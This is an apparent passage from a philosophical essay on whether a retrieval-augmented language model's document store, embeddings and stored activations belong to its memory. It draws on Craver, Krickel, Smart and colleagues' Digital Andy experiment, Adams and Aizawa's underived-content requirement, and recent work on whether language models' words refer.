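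If mutual manipulability were enough to make something a component, the customer would count as one, because what she types changes the assistant's reply and the reply changes what she types next. Krickel objects that Kaplan leaves out Craver's condition that a component must be a part. Her counterexample is that being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is a component of the other. She argues that without the parthood condition, Kaplan commits the coupling-constitution fallacy.

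Restoring the parthood condition excludes the customer only if we already know how far the assistant's activity extends, which is what we wanted to find out. Krickel answers a similar complaint by saying that parthood is only a necessary condition, so we can grant that something is a part without granting that it is a component. This is a fair reply when the whole is a person copying a pattern or a mouse swimming, since we can see roughly where the behaviour happens. But the shop's assistant has no body to show where its activity happens, and its model and database may run in different buildings.

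The text in the context window also passes the test. Changing it changes the answer, and each token of the answer is added to it. This result is less troubling, since many people already call the context window the model's working memory. But the text includes the customer's message, which seemed to be something the assistant responds to rather than a component of it.

If the assistant also used a public search engine, a change to the engine's index would change some of the assistant's answers. Search engines commonly log queries and use them to improve later results, so the assistant's searches might leave a lasting trace in the engine. The public engine would then meet the stricter standard that the shop's own files fail, even though it seems much less likely to be part of the assistant.

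Krickel raises a related difficulty, which she calls the challenge of trivial extendedness. In one experiment, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, and their arm movements were components of the copying by Craver's definition. No one would take this as proof that memory extends into the arms. She therefore adds the condition that a cognitive component must take part in every task researchers could use to test the same capacity. If people said aloud where each block should go and a computer placed it, they would show the same memory without moving their arms, so the arms are not cognitive components.

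This condition works better for retrieval systems. Take the capacity to state the shop's current refund policy. A program could send the question instead of a customer, and a microphone could replace the keyboard, but the system would still need the policy, which it gets from the store. The condition therefore excludes the customer and the keyboard but not the store. If the capacity is replying politely, though, it excludes the store too, since the model can thank a customer without any documents. Krickel accepts that one thing can be a cognitive component of one capacity and not of another. By the same reasoning, a public search engine could be a cognitive component of the capacity to report today's news. So even with Krickel's addition, Craver's test gives an answer only after someone has chosen a system and a capacity.

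### How Smart and colleagues tested Digital Andy

Smart and colleagues asked whether their chatbot, Digital Andy, was extended in the way Otto is supposed to be. Their results bear on both halves of Craver's test, though they did not set out to apply it. An earlier team had fine-tuned a language model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. Smart and colleagues wanted a similar result for Clark's philosophy without changing any weights.

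The 58 publications in Digital Andy's store were 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works, all with Clark as first author. Smart and colleagues removed the notes, figures and reference lists. They divided the text into 7,931 paragraph chunks, averaging 156 tokens, and separately into 1,086 section chunks, averaging 1,146 tokens. An online database held both sets. For each question, an app put either the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections into the prompt for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

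Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions on Clark's work and put them to the same model under four conditions. In the first two, a standing instruction told the model to impersonate Clark, and retrieval supplied paragraphs in one condition and sections in the other. The third kept the instruction but switched retrieval off. The fourth also had no retrieval, and the model was told only that it was a helpful assistant. Three questions show how the conditions differed. "Wideware" is Clark's word for things outside the brain that do part of the work of thinking, and Lolo is his cat.

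| Condition | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Question about Lolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs retrieved, impersonating Clark | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Sections retrieved, impersonating Clark | Correct | Correct | Unaware that Clark had a cat |
| No retrieval, impersonating Clark | Correct | Correct | Unaware that Clark had a cat |
| No retrieval, helpful assistant | Did not know the word | Discussed the Germanic origin of the name | Unaware that Clark had a cat |

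When instructed to impersonate Clark, the model correctly answered the questions about wideware and Otto without retrieval. The information must already have been in its weights, and the instruction was enough to bring it out. Comparing the top and bottom rows therefore doesn't show that retrieval produced the correct answers, because those two conditions also differ in the instruction. Smart and colleagues were surprised that the model could answer without retrieval, and this created a problem for their comparison with Otto.

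The question about Lolo is better evidence that the store made a difference, because the model answered it only when the search returned paragraphs rather than sections. The app lists the chunks each search returns, and the top one was a paragraph from one of Clark's books that mentions Lolo. That passage was also in one of the section chunks, but the search didn't return it, even though five sections contain more text on average than twenty paragraphs. Smart and colleagues explain that the vector for a long chunk reflects its overall subject and obscures small details such as a cat's name.

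This also matters for Clark's condition that information must be easily accessible. A fact can be in a store and still be unavailable, and its availability may depend on where someone divided the text. Deciding whether a record is part of a system's memory therefore requires considering the search as well as the record.

This evidence is modest. Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally and collected one response per question in each condition, in a single run in December 2023. Because language models usually pick tokens partly at random, a second run could have produced different answers. The researchers also never edited a chunk to see whether the answer changed to match, which would have been a more precise bottom-up test than turning retrieval on and off.

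### The redundancy problem

Otto has no memory of the museum's address, but the weights of the model behind Digital Andy already contained a good deal of information about Clark. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. If the weights already contain what the search returns, it is unclear whether the search contributes anything.

They consider a version of Inga who remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. If she relies on what she reads there, they argue, her notebook plays the same role as Otto's, and her unused memory makes no difference. Similarly, a person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have done the calculation in her head. A process can therefore be extended even when the person has an internal alternative, provided that she relies on the external one and doesn't just read it and then ignore it.

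This makes it a question of fact whether the model used the chunks. Smart and colleagues offer two signs that it did. The model occasionally mentioned the retrieved information despite being told not to, and its answers differed with retrieval on. One question was about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that brains work to minimise surprise, since a creature that wanted no surprises could simply stay in a dark, empty room. The model connected the puzzle with this theory, which Clark calls predictive processing, only when sections were retrieved.

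The first sign is weak, because a model can repeat a phrase from its prompt without using the passages the phrase refers to. The second is better, although it comes from single responses. A more decisive experiment would put the weights and the store in conflict. Clark has said that if Otto's notebook listed 56th Street, Otto would go to 56th Street. An experimenter could change the address to 56th Street throughout Digital Andy's store and ask the model where Otto goes. If it answered "56th Street", it would be relying on the store, regardless of what its weights encode.

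Smart and colleagues add that the redundancy problem arises because they chose a famous philosopher. It would not have arisen with unpublished writings, and it doesn't arise for the shop, whose refund policy changed after the model was trained. Redundancy is therefore a problem for this experiment, not for retrieval stores in general. But solving it shows only that the store influences the answer, which critics of the extended view already accept.

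### The agency problem

Otto opens his notebook himself when he wants to visit the museum, but the language model in Digital Andy never looks anything up because the app does all the searching. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. Every exchange begins and ends with the app, so they ask why we should call the app part of the model's extended process when we could equally call the model part of the app's.

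Smart and colleagues compare this with a case in which someone called George looks things up for Otto. They put the case to Digital Andy, whose answer suggested that Otto's mind could still be extended. A chatbot's opinion is not evidence for this, but Smart and colleagues themselves allow that Otto's mind might extend in this way if George were acting on Otto's request or anticipating his needs. However, they see no reason to think that the app is related to the model as George is to Otto.

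They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, because the model plays no part in triggering retrieval. According to a note in the paper, the three authors do not all agree on how important the agency problem is or what follows from it, and the text presents the view of the lead author, Paul Smart.

Smart and colleagues first define Digital Andy as the model combined with the retrieved information, but they treat it as the model alone when they discuss agency. If Digital Andy is instead the model, app and database together, it triggers its own searches and the objection about agency no longer applies, although someone then has to argue that this combination is a cognitive system. It is also unclear why triggering the search should matter so much. A smell can bring back a memory that a person wasn't looking for, and the memory is still hers, though Smart and colleagues could reply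 that her own brain retrieved it.

Krickel's phases may give the verdict a firmer basis. In Digital Andy, the search ends before the model starts work, so it cannot fall between two phases of what the model does. This depends only on the order of events, so it holds whether or not we think of a model as an agent.

Smart and colleagues think that other retrieval systems escape the problem. In active retrieval, the model can either answer from its weights or call on the store. It first drafts an answer, then calls on the store if the draft's tokens have low probabilities, which suggest that it lacks the information. This also deals with redundancy, because the search runs only when the weights seem inadequate. Smart and colleagues also mention agents that call outside services without explicit instructions, and note that ChatGPT could already search the web in this way.

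In such a system, the search can fall between two phases of the model's activity, so by Krickel's version of the test it is a much better candidate for a component. Smart and colleagues also object that, in Digital Andy, the app carries everything between the model and the database. A harness still does this when the model requests the search, whereas Otto uses his own hands and eyes. Active retrieval therefore solves the agency problem if what matters is who starts the search, but not if the link has to be direct.

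### Extended computation

Smart and colleagues set aside the mark of the cognitive by discussing extended computation instead of extended cognition. They note that researchers already describe extended mechanisms unrelated to thought, such as those behind swimming in tuna and digestion in some insects. They also quote Clark on differentiable neural computers, which are neural networks coupled to a separate data store that they can modify. One such system could find routes on the London Underground by consulting a stored map, and Clark calls this extended computing.

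Asking about computation instead of cognition makes the question easier to investigate, because no one has to decide whether a language model thinks, and engineers can list the steps that turn a question into an answer. We still have to choose between the network's computation alone and the whole system's, which also includes the search, but we can describe both exactly.

It also weakens the agency problem, which Smart and colleagues apply to both cognitive and computational extension. In ordinary software, a routine can be part of a computation that another routine started. If Digital Andy is only a computational system, it matters little that the app called both the database and the model, since all three help produce the answer. The negative verdict therefore depends on treating the model as the subject whose processes might extend, as Otto is in the original example. Calling the extension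 "computational" doesn't explain why the model should be the subject.

This approach supports a correspondingly weaker conclusion. A payroll program that looks up tax rates in a separate file also performs an extended computation, but few people would infer that the file is the program's memory in the way that Otto's notebook is supposed to be his. To get from computation to memory in that sense, a defender of the extended view still has to say what makes some computations cognitive. Adams and Aizawa answer that cognition must involve underived content. This would exclude the tax file, and they think it also excludes Otto's notebook.

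## The requirement of underived content, applied to retrieval stores

A red octagon at a junction means "stop" because road authorities chose it and drivers learned the rule. If the authorities changed the rule, the same sign would mean something else. Its meaning is an example of derived content, which depends on the conventions or interpretations of a sign's users. When a driver looks at the sign, her visual system enters a state that represents something red and eight-sided ahead of her. Nobody agreed on what this state would represent, and a visitor from a country without road signs would enter much the same state. Philosophers who accept the distinction say that the perceptual state has underived content, which doesn't depend on anyone's conventions or interpretations.

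Like the road sign, the shop's refund paragraph gets its meaning, that customers have 45 days, from the way English speakers use its words. If cognition requires underived content, the paragraph looks like a poor candidate for being part of anyone's memory.

### How a state could have meaning without a convention

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, point to several attempts to explain in natural terms how the driver's perceptual state could have a meaning that nobody gives it. On Fred Dretske's theory, a state means that something is present if the state's function within the system is to indicate that thing. A state in a frog's brain that has the function of indicating flies would mean "fly" even when a pellet set it off by mistake.

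Ruth Millikan explains underived content by natural selection. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar, and bees kept dancing over the generations because enough dances matched the nectar's location. On her theory, the dance therefore represents that location. Jerry Fodor appeals instead to laws about what causes a mental symbol. Horses cause a certain symbol, and so do some cows on dark nights. On his theory, the symbol means "horse" because cows would not cause it unless horses did, whereas horses would cause it even if cows did not.

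Adams and Aizawa don't adopt any of these theories. In *The Boundaries Still Stand*, Aizawa (2010) says that he and Adams have published criticisms of Fodor's theory and mention such theories only to show that the project is familiar. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) calls this a glaring hole in their position. He argues that no natural theory can yet explain how anyone thinks that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and that people probably get such contents from public language.

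The lack of an agreed theory of underived content is not a good reason to doubt that perceptual states have it, since people knew that things fell long before they had a theory of gravity. But it leaves Adams and Aizawa with little guidance for unfamiliar cases, and a retrieval system contains several.

### Adams and Aizawa's condition

In their 2001 paper, Adams and Aizawa hold that "cognitive states must involve intrinsic, non-derived content", using "intrinsic" to mean underived. This is a necessary condition, alongside their condition about causal processes. They think underived content exists almost only in brains, though they don't say it can't exist elsewhere. They conclude that Otto's entries are not beliefs or memories because their content is merely derived, whereas Inga's recollection has underived content and so can be a belief or memory.

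The word "involve" leaves the condition rather open. Adams and Aizawa concede in the same paper that it is unclear how far each cognitive state of each cognitive process must involve underived content. For example, the brain might use a language-like code in which some items work like punctuation marks or parentheses, affecting how other items combine without representing anything themselves. Clark took this concession to mean that the objection about underived content no longer needed an answer.

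Adams and Aizawa replied that he had not seriously tried to understand them. They clarified that a process involving no underived content at all is not cognitive. Their example is the rotation of a shape on a Tetris screen. The shape is the block that the player has to fit into a slot, not a representation of it, so its rotation involves no underived content.

Their argument against a store of English text would run as follows:

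1. A process is cognitive only if it involves some underived content.
2. The records in the store are English sentences, which have only derived content.
3. Keeping and searching these records involves no content besides theirs.
4. Therefore keeping and searching the records is not a cognitive process. *(From 1, 2 and 3.)*
5. A store is part of a cognitive system only if keeping and searching its records is itself a cognitive process.
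6. Therefore the store is not part of a cognitive system. *(From 4 and 5.)*

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject premise 1, 2, 3 or 5. Adams and Aizawa don't state premise 5 in these words. Clark inferred a similar premise from their replies, because without it they could show only that the store doesn't think by itself, which he already accepts.

### Imagined circles

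Logicians use overlapping circles, called Euler circles, to show how two groups are related. The overlap stands for whatever belongs to both groups. Clark describes someone who solves a problem by picturing such circles. He says that the overlap gets its meaning from convention, but that picturing the circles is clearly part of her thinking.

This example does not challenge premise 1, because her thinking could also involve some underived content. If the example works, it weakens premise 5 by showing that something with conventional meaning can be part of a cognitive process. Adams and Aizawa deny that it works. They accept that circles on paper get their meaning by convention, but argue that a mental image of the circles might get its meaning in some natural way, such as the one Fodor describes.

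Clark could answer that nobody would have an image with that meaning if logicians had not first established the convention. Adams and Aizawa regard this as a fact about history, not about what gives the image its content now. By comparison, they argue, nobody would have mental images of cars if the car had not been invented, but the content of those images is not a matter of convention.

We can test for the difference by imagining that only the convention changes. A road sign would have its new meaning at once. But if logicians decided tonight that the overlap stood for things in neither group, a person who hadn't heard would keep reasoning with her mental image as before. This suggests that the image's present role depends on her and not directly on the convention, which favours Adams and Aizawa.

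Adams and Aizawa also give a positive reason to think that the contents of brain states are not conventional. Members of a community can point to a yellow flag and decide that it will mean surrender. They can't do the same with a pattern of firing neurons, because nobody knows how to pick out the pattern that carries a particular thought. Adams and Aizawa allow that future science might change this.

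Menary thinks the distinction between derived and underived content is irrelevant. A person may silently think that Sydney Harbour Bridge looks beautiful in the sunlight and then say so aloud. Adams and Aizawa agree that the thought and the utterance can have the same content and differ only in how they come to have it. Menary asks why that difference should decide which of them can be cognitive. He adds that cognitive scientists ignore the difference, and cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in whose model of arithmetic people attach learned words and numerals to an inborn sense of quantity.

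Dehaene's model doesn't settle the matter, since Adams and Aizawa can treat a numeral in the head as they treat the imagined circles. But Menary's question about premise 1 is a good one, and Adams and Aizawa need to explain why it matters where content comes from.

### Dennett's denial that any content is original

Daniel Dennett attacks premise 1 more directly by denying that anything has original content, his term for underived content. He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When it detects one, it enters a state that means "quarter", but only because its makers and owners use the machine to detect quarters. Some Panamanian coins have the same size, weight and metal. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks business chose the machine to detect these coins, the same state would then mean "quarter-balboa".

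Many philosophers would accept this about a machine but insist there is a deeper fact about what a person's thoughts mean. Dennett thinks people are more elaborate versions of such a machine. On his view, our states have their meanings because of what natural selection designed us to do, and where that leaves a meaning unclear, no deeper fact settles it.

If Dennett is right, premise 1 either excludes brains along with notebooks or is false. Either way, it doesn't separate Inga's memory from Otto's. Adams and Aizawa respond in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2005) and find four claims in Dennett's paper on the subject: that humans lack original content, that they have only derived content, that there is no distinction between original and derived content, and that there is no such thing as original content. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims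 are also hard to reconcile, because humans can't have only derived content if the distinction doesn't exist.

Other critics focus on the role of natural selection. Dennett infers from the claim that selection designed us that human thoughts have derived content. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position*, argues that this inference misunderstands how selection works. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan, who also bases her theory on selection, traces her disagreement with Dennett to his view of interpretation. As she describes it, we can read purposes in nature only by interpreting it as if it had intentions, so there is always some freedom in how we read them.

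Natural selection doesn't adopt conventions or interpret anything, so content that comes from it would still be underived in Adams and Aizawa's sense, even if Dennett calls it derived. Aizawa makes a similar point against Justin Fisher, who objected that memories derive their content from perceptions. Aizawa answers that perhaps they do, but the perceptual parts of the brain don't set up a convention about what the memories will mean.

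Dennett has also suggested that having a belief consists in someone else taking a certain stance towards the believer. Adams and Aizawa object that this explanation never ends unless somebody's content is underived. In their example, Mike's belief gets its content from Ike's interpretation, which must itself have content, perhaps from a third person who interprets Ike.

Adams and Aizawa can use the regress to answer Menary. The source of content matters because content that depends on an interpreter can't explain how the interpreter understands anything. But the regress stops as soon as there is underived content somewhere, so it gives no reason to think that every part of a cognitive system must contain some. It therefore supports premise 1 but leaves premise 5 unsupported.

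### Records in use and records at rest

Clark's main reply targets premise 5. When Otto reads the museum's address and sets off, the whole process includes his brain states as he understands the words. Adams and Aizawa accept that these states have underived content, so the whole process meets their condition even though the notebook entry does not. Clark again relies on his point that a part need not share the properties of the whole.

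At the shop, the corresponding process runs from the search to the model's reply. The refund paragraph could be part of that process even though all its content is derived, as long as the model's own states have some underived content. This is disputed, but a critic who denies that they have any must conclude that the model isn't thinking either.

Clark's reply succeeds against premise 5, but it makes the condition much less useful for drawing boundaries. Like the store, the customer's message has derived content and takes part in a process that includes the model's states, so the condition no longer excludes the message. O'Regan (2010) argues in *Re-Thinking the Extended Mind* that since both sides accept underived content as necessary for a mental state, this requirement can't settle whether something outside the head is part of that state or only makes it possible. That seems right. Once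 we apply the condition to whole processes, a defender of the store still needs a separate reason to count it as a part.

A record that nobody is using is a harder case for Clark. At night, when the shop has no customers, the paragraph sits on a disk and no model is interpreting it. Clark answers that a dispositional belief is defined partly by what would happen if the occasion arose, so the record needs only a suitable link to states with underived content. To support this, he imagines Martians whose brains store bitmaps, grids of dots that reproduce the look of printed pages, and who can later call up a page and read it. Clark expects us to accept the stored bitmaps as part of the Martians' minds without hesitation, though the words in them are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook. He compares the Martians with human memory experts who recall a passage by inspecting a remembered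 image of the page.

Adams and Aizawa had not answered this example when Clark repeated it in his later reply. They could consistently deny that the bitmaps are memories, because they agree with Clark that being inside the head does not make a process cognitive. But most people would find that denial hard to accept in the case of the memory experts.

Adams and Aizawa have a better reply. A Martian's bitmap represents how the page looked without depending on any convention. The Martian's visual system produced it, and the bitmap's function is to preserve the page's appearance. On Dretske's or Millikan's theory, it would have underived content about the pattern of ink as well as derived content about, say, the museum. It would therefore pass Adams and Aizawa's condition by itself, and so would not be a counterexample to premise 5. The shop's text file has no underived content, because even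 the number that stands for each letter comes from a published standard.

Clark can fairly answer that what the Martian remembers about the museum depends on the words and not on the pattern of ink. So the example shows that conventional meaning can function as memory, but not that a record with only conventional meaning can be part of a mind. For that, Clark has to rely on his general point about parts and wholes.

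Clark also sketches a more radical reply, which attacks premise 2. Perhaps any symbol, inside or outside the head, means what it does because of its role in guiding behaviour, possibly together with its history. Otto's entries might then have acquired underived content through years of use, even though they look like ordinary English. Aizawa thinks a theory that implies this would be nearly self-refuting, because notebook entries are the standard example of derived content. But he accepts that a notebook or a machine could in principle carry underived content, and says we must judge external objects case by case.

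### Four kinds of record

Premises 2 and 3 are about English sentences, but a retrieval store can hold other things. Suppose the shop expands its assistant to save notes and reuse its earlier processing. The assistant's store might then contain the following.

| Record | What it is | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | The refund paragraph, saved as a string of characters | The harness pastes it into the prompt |
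| Embedding vector | A list of numbers that the embedding model computed from the paragraph | The search compares it with the question's vector |
| Note written by the model | A sentence such as "This customer has already returned one pair" | The harness pastes it into a later prompt |
| Stored activations | Numbers that the language model computed internally while it processed the paragraph | The software loads them into the network, which continues from there |

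Premise 2 is plainly true of the refund paragraph. If the staff agreed that "refund" in their documents would from now on mean store credit, the paragraph would state a different policy without any change to its characters. The language model, trained on ordinary English, would still tell customers that they could get their money back. Someone who takes Clark's radical view could say that the paragraph's role in the system, and so its content for the system, had stayed the same. But it is natural to say that the assistant would now be stating the policy incorrectly, which makes sense only if the staff's convention fixes what the paragraph means.

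Embedding vectors are less straightforward. No one has decided what the 700th number in a vector should mean. Training adjusted the embedding model until passages with related meanings received nearby vectors, so any content a vector has comes from its position among the others. That a computer calculated the vector from English text doesn't show that this content is derived in the relevant sense. Aizawa explains why with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. By convention, a row of four marks stands for the number four. A program adds one mark, and the new row stands for five. The machine could be said to have "derived" the new row by calculation, but the row gets its meaning from the convention about marks.

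Whether a vector's content is derived therefore depends on whether a convention covers vectors. One could argue that one does, because engineers intend nearness between vectors to stand for similarity of meaning, much as the makers of a fuel gauge intend the needle to stand for the level in the tank. But the search uses vectors without anyone interpreting them, and training, not agreement, determined which passages would be close together. On Dretske's theory, the vectors have underived content if indicating a passage's subject is their function within the system, and not merely one that engineers assign to them. It isn't obvious which is the case.

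This casts some doubt on premise 3, because the search works on vectors, not words. But it gives the defender of the store limited help, because the refund paragraph's vector represents, at most, roughly what the paragraph is about. In Smart and colleagues' experiment, the vector for a long section did not capture the mention of Clark's cat, and a vector could just as easily fail to distinguish 45 days from 30. So even if the refund paragraph's vector has underived content, that content is not the belief that customers have 45 days.

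A note that the model writes for its own later use still has derived content, though it may seem closer to a memory. Otto also wrote his own entries, and Adams and Aizawa count their content as derived. "This customer has already returned one pair" means what it does because of how English speakers use the words, no matter who or what wrote it. The note has this meaning even if the model has no states with underived content. If the model does have such states, the note expresses them in a public language, as Otto's entries express his thoughts.

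The verdict would be less certain if an agent developed a shorthand that no person had designed or could read. Suppose it began saving the string "q7" after returns, and this reliably caused it to refuse a second return. No public convention would give "q7" a meaning. One could call its regular use a private convention, like a knot that someone ties in a handkerchief as a reminder. But the knot's meaning depends on what the person had in mind. If the model has nothing in mind when it writes "q7", only the string's role in the system could fix its content, and a theory such as Dretske's might count that content as underived.

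Stored activations raise the most serious doubt about premise 2. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Software can save some of these activations after the model processes a long document, then load them when another question about the document arrives. The model continues roughly as if it had just processed the document. A different model normally couldn't use the saved activations, although any model that handles English could use the original text.

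No convention gives these numbers a meaning, so any content they have must come from the network's training and from their role in its later computation. The activations encode an English paragraph, and the network would not have had them without the conventions of English. But by the reasoning that Adams and Aizawa applied to the imagined circles, this dependence is a fact about history, and it does not make the activations inherit the paragraph's conventional meaning. Their content can be underived even if nobody can point to the number that means "45 days", because Adams and Aizawa allow underived content to be spread over the whole state of a system without any part having content of its own.

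Their point about access gives less support to the claim that activations have underived content. Nobody can assign a meaning to a pattern of neurons because nobody can identify the right one, but engineers can locate, copy and alter every stored activation, so they could adopt a convention about what a given pattern meant. They haven't done so, and if they did, the network would use the pattern exactly as before.

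The contrast between Inga's memory and Otto's notebook depends on her belief about the museum having underived content even while she is asleep and the belief is doing nothing. Someone who accepts that contrast can't deny that stored activations have underived content merely because they are numbers on a disk until the network loads them. Stored activations have underived content only if the network's activations have it while the network is running, and it is hard to see why saving an exact copy for the same network to use later would remove it. Comparing stored activations with Otto's notebook therefore can't establish premise 2 for them, because the premise's truth depends on whether the network itself has any underived content.

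## Whether the weights themselves have underived content

Suppose the developer retrains the shop's model on the refund paragraph, so that the model can state the 45-day rule without a search. The rule is now in the weights as well as in the store. The requirement of underived content can distinguish these two copies only if something in the model has underived content. The weights are only settings, so the most likely candidates are the activations that the network computes with them. Let us say that the weights pass the requirement if those activations have some underived content, and that the store passes if its records do, which gives four possible combinations.

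| Do the weights pass? | Does the store pass? | What follows for the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The requirement separates the model from its store |
| Yes | Yes | The requirement gives no reason to exclude the store |
| No | No | The requirement excludes the weights too, so the model isn't thinking and there is no thinking for the store to be part of |
| No | Yes | The requirement counts against the weights but not against the store |

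Only the first row helps the objection, and even then a critic must also assume that every part of a cognitive system has to meet the underived-content requirement by itself, which Clark rejects. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that nothing has original content must put people and their notebooks in the third row. The fourth row would be an odd description of a store of English text, but it could describe a store of brain-activity recordings attached to a model trained only on text.

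### Meaning inherited from human text

One reason to think that the weights lack underived content is that models learn from text that people wrote. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a tool for processing and querying text and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. The obvious difficulty is that a model, unlike a library, produces sentences that nobody has written before.

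Lederman and Mahowald explain how new sentences could still inherit their meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet and has what they call basic meaning. The word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the page fell into the machine by accident, because a causal chain leads back to the biographer's word. They call this meaning derivative. A program that copied single words at random from biographies would likewise produce words that refer. If it happened to produce a sensible sentence, though, the sentence as a whole would be a fluke and mean nothing, like a sentence the wind had blown in the sand.

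A slightly better program takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with another copied name. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program preserves the original's structure. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that modern language models preserve intelligibility. They produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would almost certainly produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence therefore inherits from the training text both the meanings of its words and whatever binds the words together.

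This explains how the shop's assistant could tell a customer something new and meaningful even if its weights fail the requirement, but it isn't evidence that they fail. Lederman and Mahowald's distinction, which is about written words, differs from Adams and Aizawa's. The biographer's "Shakespeare" has basic meaning for Lederman and Mahowald but derived content for Adams and Aizawa, because it depends on the conventions of English. Bibliotechnism also leaves open whether a model's activations have underived content. Neurons that detect visual edges have underived content on the usual theories, although a neuron has no beliefs or intentions.

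### Names that a model introduces

Lederman and Mahowald argue that names a model makes up are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald did not check the training data, but probably no one had used the name for him before, in which case it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. In a second case, which they describe but did not test, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names a part of it, so the thing named is also new.

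If bibliotechnism is true, the new name must get its reference from some human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

| Whose intentions might fix the reference | How they would do it | Lederman and Mahowald's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Their ratings brought its use of words into line with human aims | Models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text |
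| The model's creators | They intended its words to have their usual meanings, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to be a temperature | If another team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, its text would be meaningless |
| The user | She intends the name to stand for whoever fits the description | The name would still seem to refer if a random process had written the prompt |
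| The reader | The text means what a reader would take it to mean | Words blown in the sand would seem to be meaningful too |

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising reply, and add that a bibliotechnist could deny that the new names refer. All these replies would leave the new names with derived content or none.

A simpler reply may be that a convention could supply the reference without any particular person's intention. English speakers commonly treat a name introduced with a description as standing for whoever fits it, and "Marion Starlight" comes with a description of Robespierre, in words whose meanings the model could have inherited. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the convention applies only when somebody has introduced the name, and that a machine without intentions can't introduce one. But the photocopier in their example produces words that refer, though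 it intends nothing, so it isn't clear why introducing a name should be different.

### From behaviour to beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald also take seriously the possibility that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That hypothesis explains the model's answer simply and predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should count the new names as some evidence that models have intentions, though they don't argue for interpretationism itself.

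As Lederman and Mahowald state the theory, whether a model has such intentions depends on how good an explanation citing them would be, even if no one ever gives it. A model could therefore have intentions before anyone interpreted it, and their content could be underived. Adams and Aizawa raised a regress against Dennett on the ground that intentions that depend on interpretation would have derived content, but this version of the theory doesn't require an actual interpreter.

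Interpretationism is less useful for separating the weights from the store. The shop's assistant behaves as if it believes that customers have 45 days, and would behave in much the same way whether it recalled the rule from its weights or found it by a search. An interpretationist can therefore attribute the belief to the whole assistant in both cases. The theory gives no reason to say that only one copy of the rule has underived content.

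The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a stronger claim in their "Whole Hog Thesis", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes. They claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" whose words reflect mental states such as knowledge and desire. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them together. If their thesis is true, and Adams and Aizawa are right that cognition requires some underived content, then ChatGPT must have some.

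Adams and Aizawa could reverse this reasoning and say that ChatGPT is not a cognitive agent unless someone can show that it has underived content. People's attributions of beliefs and desires to ChatGPT are weak evidence, because people may make them whatever is going on inside the machine. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If software picked each reply from an enormous list of prepared answers, users might still explain the replies by beliefs and desires, yet the list would have only derived content. Settling whether the model has underived content requires looking at how it produces its answers.

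### Reference through a speech community

People often argue that models cannot have meaningful states because they have only received text, and text alone doesn't connect a system with things like apples or refunds. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer this argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a story about Luke, a logic student. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message, and ants at a picnic happen to trace the same sentence in the sand.

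Unlike the ants' pattern, which is about nobody, Luke's message is about Peano. It is false, and the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word still refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence would also refer to Peano if it belonged to that community. They think the model is much more like Luke than like the ants because it uses language in ordinary ways, though they don't claim to prove that it belongs to the community.

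*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes the comparison. Luke can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so his ignorance doesn't show that a speaker can refer without an intention. If reference does require an intention, and models have none, their words don't refer, just as the ants' pattern doesn't. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example suggests otherwise, since a copied word still refers. But the copy depends on an author who had intentions, and a critic could say that a model's new sentences have no such author.

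Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the reference they describe is derived. A community uses "Peano" for a certain man by convention, and the words in the shop's refund paragraph get their meanings the same way. Their argument would therefore show that the model's replies are as meaningful as the text in the store, which doesn't help distinguish the two.

Luke's thoughts about Peano may be no different, since he can have them only because other people have used the name. If that made their content derived, most thoughts about historical figures would have derived content too. Adams and Aizawa can avoid this conclusion by treating the community's role as a fact about history, as they did with the imagined circles. The same reply would work for a model's activations, but someone would still have to show that the activations have content at all, as Luke's thoughts do.

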